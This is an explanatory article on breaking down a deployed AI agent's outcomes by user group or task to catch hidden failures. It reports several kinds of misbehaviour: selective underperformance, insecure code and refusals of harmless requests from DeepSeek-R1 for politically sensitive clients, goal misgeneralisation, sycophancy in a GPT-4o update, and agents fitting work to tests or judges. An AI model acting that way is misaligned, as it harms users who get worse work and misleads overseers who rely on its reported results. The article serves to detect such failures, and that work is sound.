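# Disaggregated outcome monitoring: catching subtle misbehaviour in deployed AI agents

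## What averages hide about a deployed agent

Disaggregated outcome monitoring means breaking down a deployed AI agent's results by user group, task type or context to find failures that don't show up in the overall figures. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Companies deploy agents to answer support tickets, process claims and change software, often at a volume too large for staff to check by hand, so they rely on numbers to track how the work is going.

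An outcome is a recorded result of one task, such as a success, a defect, a refusal or a correction that someone had to make later. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists abstentions, human overrides and incidents weighted by severity among the outputs that operators can track in the field. An aggregate metric is one figure computed from the outcomes of all an agent's tasks, such as the share that ended without a defect. A slice is a subset of the tasks defined by user group, task type or context, for example all refund requests or all tasks from customers who write in Portuguese.

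Most operators watch aggregate metrics and raise an alert when one crosses a threshold. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which covers agents in audit, finance and other regulated work, argues that frequent, easy cases dominate any mean, so rare and severe failures barely change it. The paper concludes that "mean-based monitoring creates false confidence". Less severe failures can escape notice in the same way if they are concentrated in a small part of the work.

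Concentrated failure can be an ordinary quality problem, but goal misgeneralisation and selective underperformance would also take this form. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, an agent that learned its job where closing a ticket nearly always meant solving the problem might, when handling billing disputes, become very good at persuading customers to close tickets without solving their problems. Selective underperformance occurs when an agent does worse than it can for some users, tasks or contexts, with or without anything like intent. For example, a coding agent might write careful tests for most clients but skip them for one, even though it writes them for the same code when that client's name is removed.

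### One bad slice in two hundred

Suppose an agent does 200,000 tasks a month and 5% of them end in a defect. Its operator sorts the tasks into 200 slices, some with thousands of tasks and some with about a hundred. Then the defect rate in one slice of 2,000 tasks rises from 5% to 8%, while everything else stays the same. That slice now produces 160 defects instead of 100. The monthly total rises from 10,000 to 10,060, and the overall rate from 5% to 5.03%.

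A rise in the monthly defect rate from 5% to 5.03% is small enough to be chance. Even an agent that never changed would seldom produce exactly 10,000 defects in a month, just as 200 coin tosses seldom give exactly 100 heads. The standard error measures how far a rate typically differs from its long-run value by chance. For a defect rate *p* over *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 200,000, this is 0.049 percentage points, or about 97 defects, so the rise of 0.03 points is about 0.6 standard errors. For the slice, *n* is 2,000 and the standard error is 0.49 points, so the rise of 3 points is about 6 standard errors.

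Both results come from the same 60 extra defects. The overall figure spreads them over a hundred times as many tasks, which makes the rise in the rate a hundred times smaller but the standard error only ten times smaller, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If the fault persisted, the operator would need 100 months of overall figures to see it as clearly as in one month of figures for the slice.

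Small slices are noisy, though, which makes faults harder to detect. In a slice of 100 tasks, the same fault would raise the number of defects from five to eight. The standard error at that size is 2.2 percentage points, so the slice's defect rate would be only 1.4 standard errors above the baseline rate the operator compares it with.

| Where the operator looks | Tasks | Defects at 5% | Defects with the fault | Rise in standard errors | p-value |
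|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (fault in the large slice) | 200,000 | 10,000 | 10,060 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Large slice | 2,000 | 100 | 160 | about 6 | about 0.00000001 |
| Small slice with the same fault | 100 | 5 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.13 |

The p-value in the last column is the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. An agent still running at 5% would show 10,060 or more defects in over a quarter of all months. It would show eight or more in the small slice about one month in eight, and 160 or more in the large slice about once in a hundred million months. Because the calculation assumes that the agent is fine, the p-value is not the probability that the agent is fine. A p-value of 0.13 therefore doesn't show that the agent is fine on the small slice. Eight defects in 100 tasks would be unremarkable whether the true rate was 5% or 8%.

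A test's power is the probability that it flags a real difference of a given size. An operator might flag any result with a p-value below 0.05, a common threshold for a single test, though a team that checks 200 slices every month needs a stricter one. With the 0.05 threshold, the test flags the large slice at about 117 defects. A true rate of 8% almost always produces more than that, so the power is above 99.9%. The test flags the small slice at ten or more defects, which a true rate of 8% produces in only about 28% of months. The test on the overall rate has even less power. It flags the fault in about 15% of months, and it would raise a false alarm in 5% of months if there were no fault. When a test with so little power flags nothing, that is weak evidence that all is well. The number of tasks a slice needs for a given power follows from the same square root.

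This calculation assumes that the operator knows the 5% exactly and that tasks are independent. The operator actually estimates the 5% from the other 198,000 tasks, but that estimate is accurate to within about 0.05 points, so the first assumption barely affects the result. The second is shakier. If one customer resubmits the same broken file forty times and the agent fails on it each time, the slice contains much less information than 2,000 separate tasks would, and "6 standard errors" overstates the evidence. Even a real 8% rate may not indicate misbehaviour, since the slice may have received harder tasks that month.

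### Why reading transcripts is not enough

An operator could instead read transcripts, the full records of what the agent wrote and did in each task. This works well for acts that are alarming even when they happen once. If an agent deletes a customer's database or invents a receipt, the operator should investigate after seeing one transcript rather than wait for the rate of such acts to rise.

The failures in the bad slice may look like ordinary mistakes. The typical defect might be a careless answer, such as quoting last year's refund deadline, that the agent gives in every slice. Of the 160 defective transcripts in the bad slice, about 100 would have occurred anyway, and nothing in the text distinguishes the other 60. A single defective task is only 1.6 times as likely at a rate of 8% as at 5%, so finding one is weak evidence that the slice is bad. A reviewer who drew transcripts at random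 from the whole month would have to read about 3,300 of them for each surplus failure, and would then take it for an ordinary mistake. The problem is visible only in the number of defects. Once a slice stands out, reviewers can read its transcripts to find out what the agent is doing wrong there, which they can't learn from the rate alone.

AI incident databases, which collect failures one by one, have the same problem. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) repeat a question from Paeth and colleagues about how such databases can capture a harm that thousands of people share and that is "potentially unobservable at the individual level".

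### The state of practice

Rao and colleagues wrote their study for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The center held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people at a meeting of NIST's AI Consortium. It also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the findings into six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The study catalogues what practitioners find difficult. It is based on notes of what people said and a literature search that closed in June 2025, and it does not count how many operators monitor well or badly.

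Participants complained of "a lack of standards" for monitoring after deployment. They said that it is often unclear what to measure, and they did not know what the plan was after someone found an anomaly. They asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds for how far a system may drift from them. The correct answers needed to check an agent's work often arrive late, are expensive to obtain, or never arrive.

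One participant called measuring and recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Ignoring it is perhaps the most damaging gap on the list for anyone comparing slices. A dashboard that shows 8% without a standard error looks the same whether the figure comes from 2,000 tasks, where it is close to proof of a change, or from 100 tasks, where it is almost no evidence.

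To compare user groups, an operator has to know something about its users. Rao and colleagues found that operators often don't know whether they are serving children, doctors or offices, which affects how serious a failure is. But finer slices make it easier to identify the people in them. Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying patterns of use, called this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The slice of 100 tasks has the least statistical power and is the most likely to expose somebody. One workshop participant asked how to see that "certain groups aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event". The study lists this question as a gap and offers no method for answering it.

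Health care has decades of practice in monitoring drugs and devices after sale. Yet *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, by Dolin, Li and colleagues, cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper lists detecting subgroups whose results deteriorate more than other people's as an open problem.

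Work on failures also tends to stop at detection, according to *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, which proposes sorting failures automatically by how severe their consequences are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* borrows a fuller routine from older industries, where engineers report each failure, analyse it, correct the cause and then check whether the correction worked. For that check, the paper models failures as recurring events whose rate may depend on the model version, the tools or the memory settings. This is a kind of disaggregation, by how the operator has configured the system rather than by user group.

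### The legal duty in the European Union

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses one. High-risk systems include those used for hiring, education and access to essential services, and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but an ordinary coding assistant would not.

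*Article 72*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the provider's monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems, which matters for agents that work in teams. Monitoring should be proportionate to the risk and must follow a written plan in the technical documentation. Its purpose, as defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

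Article 72 does not mention slices, error rates or statistical uncertainty, and a provider that tracked a single average would not obviously breach its wording. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the monitoring plan, which could fill the gap. Providers will be free to ignore the template, because the same amendments removed the Commission's power to impose one.

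It is debatable when this duty starts to apply. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, but shortly before then an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists it as in force for makers of AI in regulated products. But the postponed sections contain both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that reach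 the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The duty therefore probably has little practical force before December 2027.

To compare outcomes across some user groups, an operator needs sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the processing of that data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment to the Act, Article 4a, lets providers and deployers of any AI system process such data, exceptionally and with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

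## Which kinds of misbehaviour show up as differences between groups

Splitting outcomes by group reveals a fault only if the fault affects some recorded groups more often than others. An operator who suspects a fault should therefore first work out what pattern it would leave in the records. In the earlier example of an agent handling 200,000 tasks a month, the fault stood out because all 60 extra defects fell in one recorded group of 2,000 tasks.

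The same 60 defects could instead fall on 2,000 tasks that share an unrecorded feature, such as a phrase in the customer's instructions, and are scattered across the whole workload. A slice of 2,000 tasks would then contain about 20 of these tasks and gain less than one defect, so every slice's defect rate would rise from 5% to about 5.03%. An agent that had become very slightly more careless about everything would produce the same figures, so the breakdown would neither detect the two faults nor tell them apart.

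Aggregate metrics easily catch large faults that affect every slice equally, if the faults are new. A rise from 5% to 6% in every slice would lift the overall rate by about 20 standard errors in a single month. But the operator needs a baseline from outside the current data, such as last month's rate or another model's. If the fault has been there since launch, comparing with last month or between slices won't reveal it, because the rates are all equally bad.

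Some evenly spread faults also corrupt the recorded outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. An operator who counted approvals as successes would see high success rates in every group.

Other faults are too rare to show up as differences between groups. An act that occurs once in 100,000 tasks happens about twice a month across the whole workload, but only about once in four years in a group of 2,000 tasks a month. Even if it were ten times as common in that group, the operator would wait five months on average for a single case.

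| Pattern of the fault | What the figures by slice show | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in a recorded slice | 8% in one slice, 5% elsewhere | The breakdown itself |
| Triggered by an unrecorded feature | About 5.03% everywhere | Recording the feature, or varying it in a test |
| Spread evenly | About 5.03% everywhere | An earlier period or another model, if the fault is large enough |
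| Too rare to count | Almost always no cases | Investigating each case |

Most real triggers probably overlap partly with something the operator records. If a trigger raises the defect rate by *d* percentage points and occurs in shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the tasks in two otherwise similar slices, the slices' defect rates differ by *d*(*s*₁ − *s*₂). The gap is the full *d* when every task in one slice contains the trigger and no task in the other does. A trigger that adds 20 points but occurs in 5% of one slice and 1% of the other produces a gap of 0.8 points. A small gap can therefore mean a mild fault that affects every task in one slice, or a severe fault that affects a few.

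Logs are unlikely to record some triggers of misbehaviour. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents stray from an assigned objective during long tasks. Agents built on recent models mostly kept to the objective, but many strayed when they were started with a record of earlier steps by a weaker agent that had strayed. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A company that has a cheap model begin tasks and a stronger one finish them could trigger this drift every day. Sorting its logs by customer and type of task would not reveal the problem unless the logs also recorded the handover.

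### Insecure code for politically sensitive clients

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote less secure code for some clients than for others. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. They then varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, by adding a few words about who the code was for. These additions had no bearing on the coding tasks. One version asked for code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and others named the United States, Hong Kong, Tibet, Uyghurs, the Islamic State and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

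CrowdStrike combined each of the 121 system prompt configurations, including the plain one, with all 50 tasks. It ran every combination five times, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. This produced 30,250 answers per model, or 250 per configuration. An LLM judge, a language model used for grading, scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, one human annotator scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same criteria, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

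CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. DeepSeek-R1 refused outright in 45% of the Falun Gong cases, whereas Western models nearly always wrote the code. It often drafted a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning text and then returned a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

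An operator would find the refusals much sooner than the insecure code, because customers notice when they get nothing. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. It produced a complete application with a sign-up form and an administrators' page, but no working login check, so anyone could open that page and see users' data. Severe flaws appeared every time the researchers repeated the request. For comparison, they also requested a website for a football fan club, which had much less serious flaws. An operator who recorded only whether the software ran would have logged the insecure sites as successes.

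CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to establish the cause, but it suggested an unintended side effect of training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply may have taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which could then have affected unrelated work. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on something narrow leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* relays other hypotheses from the Washington Post, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of training material from places like Tibet. Each explanation would produce the same gap in vulnerability rates, so the rates can't be used to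 tell which is right.

The size of the gap is also in doubt. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare), suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". CrowdStrike gave an exact vulnerability rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in any other setting, and Uren assumed that those rates were lower. With 121 configurations, the highest rates would look somewhat alarming even if the additions made no difference.

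The comparison is also confounded, because the Tibet prompt mentions an industrial control system as well as Tibet. An earlier release of the findings, which OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) dates to September, helps to separate the two effects. According to Tom's Hardware, 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system was flawed when the prompt named no disfavoured group. If the two releases used the same scoring, the control system accounts for nearly half of the rise from 19% to 27.2%, and Tibet added only 4.4 points. With 250 answers per configuration, that is 68 flawed answers against 57, a difference of about 1.1 standard errors. The figure for the Islamic State in the same release was 42.1%, a gap of 19 points that is much harder to attribute to chance, although many operators would not want their agent to work for the Islamic State at all.

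*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes an attempt to repeat the study. The team compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral prompt on 20 tasks, five runs each, and saw no noticeable difference. It also saw none with simpler yes-or-no grading, or on 282 samples from a public security test that uses fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. But with only 100 answers per prompt, the experiment would pass the usual 0.05 significance threshold less than half the time if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%. The team's graders also rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without triggers, which left little room for a rise. The team warns that the failure may be due to its own approach, since CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

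The effect may well exist, but the difference between 27.2% and 19% is poor evidence of its size. Even an effect that large would be hard to find in ordinary monitoring. If an operator tracked clients in Asia as a group and 2% of the group's tasks mentioned Tibet, an 8.2-point increase on those tasks would raise the group's rate by 0.16 points. CrowdStrike found the effect by guessing the trigger in advance, and acknowledged that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate.

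### Worse answers for less educated users

A user's characteristics can matter as well as a client's. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added a short autobiography before multiple-choice questions and changed nothing else. One autobiography described a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston, and another a man from a Russian village with little schooling, written in broken English. The questions came from SciQ (1,000 science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that target common misconceptions). The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the small Llama 3-8B, all of which have long since been replaced.

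All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA when the autobiography described a less educated person or a non-native English speaker. Results on the science questions were more mixed, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. Claude Opus also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came with no autobiography. In one case it identified nuclear bombs as the answer to a question about heat when no user was described, but told the Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives. The model had shown that it could answer the question, so this is a clear case of selective underperformance.

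Neither trait raised refusals by itself. Claude Opus refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners, about the same as with no autobiography. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in an experiment that varied education and country separately:

| Claude Opus on science questions | More education | Less education |
|---|---|---|
| User from the United States | 94.1% correct | 91.7% correct |
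| User from Iran | 94.8% correct | 69.3% correct |

An operator would see the problem at once if they broke these results down by both country and education, but could miss it if they used education alone. If Iranians made up 5% of the less educated users, accuracy for all less educated users would be 90.6%, only about a point below the figure for less educated Americans.

Each cell in the table rests on a single invented person, so the table doesn't measure how the model treated Iranians in general. In another of the paper's experiments, with different autobiographies, Claude Opus answered about 80% of science questions correctly for less educated Iranian users, 11 points better than in the table. Asking a thousand questions measures the effect of one autobiography precisely but shows little about how much the effect would differ with another. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that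 their generated autobiographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. They suggest that the differences may come from bias in the training data and from human raters who rewarded models for confirming the raters' existing beliefs.

The autobiographies also changed two things at once, since the less fluent users described themselves as foreign and wrote differently. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) later separated these in *Who's Asking?* by varying what users disclosed about themselves, such as their expertise or how readily they believe things, while keeping the writing style roughly constant. They used only factual questions whose answers don't depend on who asks. They found that these disclosures could make answers less reliable across six models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

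Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, did the reverse and varied the writing without describing the writer. They took prompts that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots, mostly requests for help with writing, and had a language model translate each into English at set levels of fluency. Each of five aspects of the English, including vocabulary, organisation and spelling, was set from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). They ran 5,000 of these prompts on 34 open-weight models. An LLM judge graded the responses out of five, using a good translation of the original request to show what the user had meant.

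Each extra point on an aspect of a prompt's fluency was associated with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality, compared with a gain of about 0.21 points from using a model ten times larger. Spelling mistakes did not carry over into the responses, but weak organisation and thin vocabulary did. However, when the researchers compared pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning, better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses. How relevant and well developed the prompt's ideas were had one of the stronger effects. Part of the gap may therefore arise because some prompts contain less information, which no model could fully make up for.

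Refusals also still vary between groups. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests when the prompt includes a demographic description. It reports that the choice of model affected this rate most, but that some descriptions relating to race, gender and religion also changed it. Newer model families generally refused less than their predecessors, although newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more.

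None of this work exactly repeats the 2024 study with current models, and the direction of the effect can change from one model to the next. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B programming problems with one of 18 descriptions of the developer, which varied by nationality, gender and experience. They compared the results with those from a neutral prompt. Gemini's code was correct less often with a description, by 1.54 percentage points on average. GPT-OSS improved with all 18 descriptions, by between 3.4% and 5.7%. Security flaws did not vary systematically with the type of developer in either model. This suggests that mentioning who the code is for need not make it less secure. It doesn't contradict CrowdStrike's result, which came from a different model and politically charged descriptions.

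The GPT-OSS result also shows how the choice of baseline affects what an operator sees. All 18 groups gained at least 3.4% over a neutral prompt, but they differed from each other by at most 2.3 points. An operator who compared the groups only with each other would miss the larger effect, which is that any description changes the work. If a live agent always receives its users' nationality and level of experience, its logs contain no neutral group to compare with.

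### An agent that runs past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation can leave an especially clear pattern, provided the operator divides the tasks into the right groups. In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and pits, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, against a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it.

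The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, so nothing had favoured the intended goal over the other. To work out what the agent had learned, the team also built levels in which it could pass through the end wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

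An average can hide this behaviour. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of agent, which got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins. If this agent collected the coin in 98% of ordinary levels, and only 2% of the levels it met after deployment had the coin somewhere unusual, its overall success rate would be 97.2% instead of 98%. Splitting the same results by the coin's position would show 98% for ordinary levels and 59% for the unusual ones.

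Even the 59% needs a baseline, because on its own it might suggest an agent that seeks coins but isn't very good at finding them in unfamiliar places. Armstrong and colleagues ran a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right, at random, and ignored the coin. It still got the coin in 55.50% of levels by bumping into it on the way. The trained agent did less than four points better, possibly because it was better at staying alive.

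Dividing the results into smaller groups makes the pattern even clearer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that scores were low when the coin lay in the middle of the level, because the agent typically passed it and ran to the end. It also found that when the coin's position varied within the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find it anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) used a similar game in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. They took 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, moved only the cheese, and coloured each square of a map by how well the mouse did when the cheese was there. Some agents succeeded only when the cheese was in or near the corner. Harder mazes can't explain the difference,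 because the walls were the same in every level.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. When the cheese is in the corner, both goals lead to the same square, so success doesn't show which goal the agent has. In two of their three games, ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal unless about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, but Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough for a large improvement in CoinRun. For an operator, the most informative slices are those where the intended goal and a plausible substitute would lead to different actions. For the support agent that may have learned to close tickets instead of solving problems, those are the tickets that are easy to close but hard to solve.

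A low success rate in such a slice doesn't by itself show that the agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may just find those tasks difficult. Langosco and colleagues separately counted failures where the agent died or got stuck and failures where it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. Many failures of the second kind point to a capable agent with the wrong goal. The support agent's operator could similarly track how often tickets close and how often customers come back with the same problem. If the agent couldn't handle billing disputes, fewer of them would close. If it had learned to close tickets without solving the problem, the closure rate would stay high while returns increased.

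The agents in these games were small networks trained from scratch, far simpler than an agent built on a large language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides a closer case, in which a language model navigated grids towards a goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the key served no purpose, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Given a choice of two paths, one with a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from games in its training data. The example is mild, since a detour for a key need not stop the agent from reaching the goal, but an operator who logged only whether the agent arrived would have missed the habit.

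### From controlled tests to live records

All of these results come from controlled tests. The researchers chose the feature, gave the model the same or closely matched tasks with and without it, and compared the answers. Zhou and colleagues came closest to live use by starting from real prompts, but they rewrote those prompts and collected new answers. None of the researchers found a fault by breaking down a deployed agent's logs by group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues described their set-up as unusual and called for studies of real users.

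Effects in live use could be weaker or stronger than in the experiments. Few people describe their education and their village at the start of a request, so the cues will often be fainter. But assistants increasingly store facts about their users and include those facts with later requests. Gupta and colleagues designed their prompts to imitate this, by presenting the developer's description as background information instead of telling the model to play a role. An agent with such a memory could receive the same cue on every task for the same person, and a fault that looked small in a single answer would then repeatedly affect that person's work.

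Live records also lack the matching that made the experiments convincing. Less fluent users may ask for different things, and clients in a politically sensitive region may have older systems that are harder to secure. Outcomes could then differ between these groups and others even if the agent treated everyone alike, and a real fault could go unseen if the affected users had easier tasks. An agent might also behave differently in a test than at work, and the fault would then appear only in the live records.

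## Choosing an outcome that can be trusted

The usefulness of live records depends on how well the recorded outcomes measure the agent's work. If an operator counts closed tickets as successes, an agent that talks customers into closing tickets will appear successful in every slice, however finely the operator divides the data. Measurement errors can also differ between slices, which can create false gaps in performance or hide real ones.

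| Outcome | Delay | Cost | Who or what is missing | How the agent can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Minutes | Low, once someone has written the tests | Tasks without tests, and faults the tests don't cover | Fit the work to the tests, or edit tests it has access to |
| Later reversals and repairs | Days to weeks | Low to count, high to verify | Faults that nobody noticed or bothered to fix | Repair its own work, or make faults hard to notice |
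| Expert review | Hours to days | High | Every task outside the sample | Make poor work look convincing |
| LLM judge | Minutes | Low | Almost nothing, but its errors may vary by slice | Use wording that the judge favours |
| User ratings | Immediate | Very low | Users who don't leave a rating | Flatter the user |

Complaints are another source of outcome data, but they need their own methods. Outcomes that are quick and cheap to measure are also fairly easy for an agent to influence, so an operator will usually want to measure a cheap outcome for every task and an expensive one for a sample of tasks.

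### Passing tests and needing repairs

Automated tests check code quickly, but they check only some of what matters. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 code changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed a benchmark's automated tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR concluded that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the original problem. The agents used models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, couldn't revise their work after feedback.

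The maintainers' judgments were also imperfect. METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without revealing who wrote what, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore scored agents relative to that 68%, so an agent with 34% approval would score 50%. On this scale, approval was still 24 points below the pass rate on the tests. An operator who skips this adjustment will mistake ordinary disagreement between reviewers for defects. However, with only 47 changes, the 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its error margins.

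Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may fail a different but valid solution. If some projects have stricter tests than others, the agent will appear to do worse on those projects.

Later repairs reveal some of the faults that tests miss, but an operator must work out which repairs belong to which fault. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 changes by coding agents for 30 days after popular open-source projects merged them. For 22.9% of the changes, someone later merged a fix that touched at least one of the same files. Human annotators and an LLM judge then checked whether each fix corrected a problem that the earlier change had introduced, and only 4.5% of the changes had such a fix. Half of the fixes came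 within a week, so an operator who waited only seven days would miss the rest.

Whose fixes are counted matters even more. The agent that wrote a change also made 69.6% of the verified fixes, and this share varied between agents. OpenAI's Codex had 6.1 verified fixes per 100 changes and GitHub's Copilot had a similar 5.5. If only human fixes are counted, Codex had 2.3 and Copilot had 0.3, although Copilot's figure rests on just two fixes. An operator who recorded only human fixes would conclude that Codex's work was far worse.

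Agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a verified fix compared with human changes to the same projects (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This estimate includes only faults that someone found. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes had no recorded human review, so some faults probably went unnoticed.

Repairs can also rise because developers are busier. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of a change labelled as AI-written than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which defects in the earlier change shouldn't cause. The paper's direct estimate of the increase in fixes beyond the increase in features was 0.3 points, well within the range of chance. The company's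 data didn't show which files each change touched, so the paper describes its result as suggestive. New features serve here as a placebo outcome, one that the suspected fault should not affect. An operator can apply the same check to a slice by comparing repairs with unrelated follow-up work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, but they misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update.

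Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. It looked at aggregate metrics for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users seemed to like the update. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good too, but none of the checks required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

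OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company doesn't say which signal exposed the fault.

The ratings had also helped to cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI had therefore trained the model partly to earn users' approval, and then used that approval to evaluate it.

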